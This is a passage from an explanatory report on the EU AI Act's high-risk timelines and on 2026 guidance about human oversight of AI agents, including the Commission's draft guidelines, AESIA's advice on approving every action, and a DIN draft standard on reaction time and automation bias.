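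The rules are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that maintains a booking website would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helps control an electricity grid might.

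Official guidance from 2026 has so far dealt mainly with which systems are covered. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, leave the requirements to later guidelines. The drafts do affect reviewers in one way, because a company cannot escape the high-risk category by adding a person to the process, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

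AESIA's guide goes further on Article 14, but parts of it fit poorly with the evidence on fatigue. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person approve every action beforehand, even when there are many, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. The advice is sound for actions that could cause such harm, but applying it to every action of a busy system would produce the queue that the travel company started with.

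A European standard may address time directly. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft standard on human oversight, has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October.
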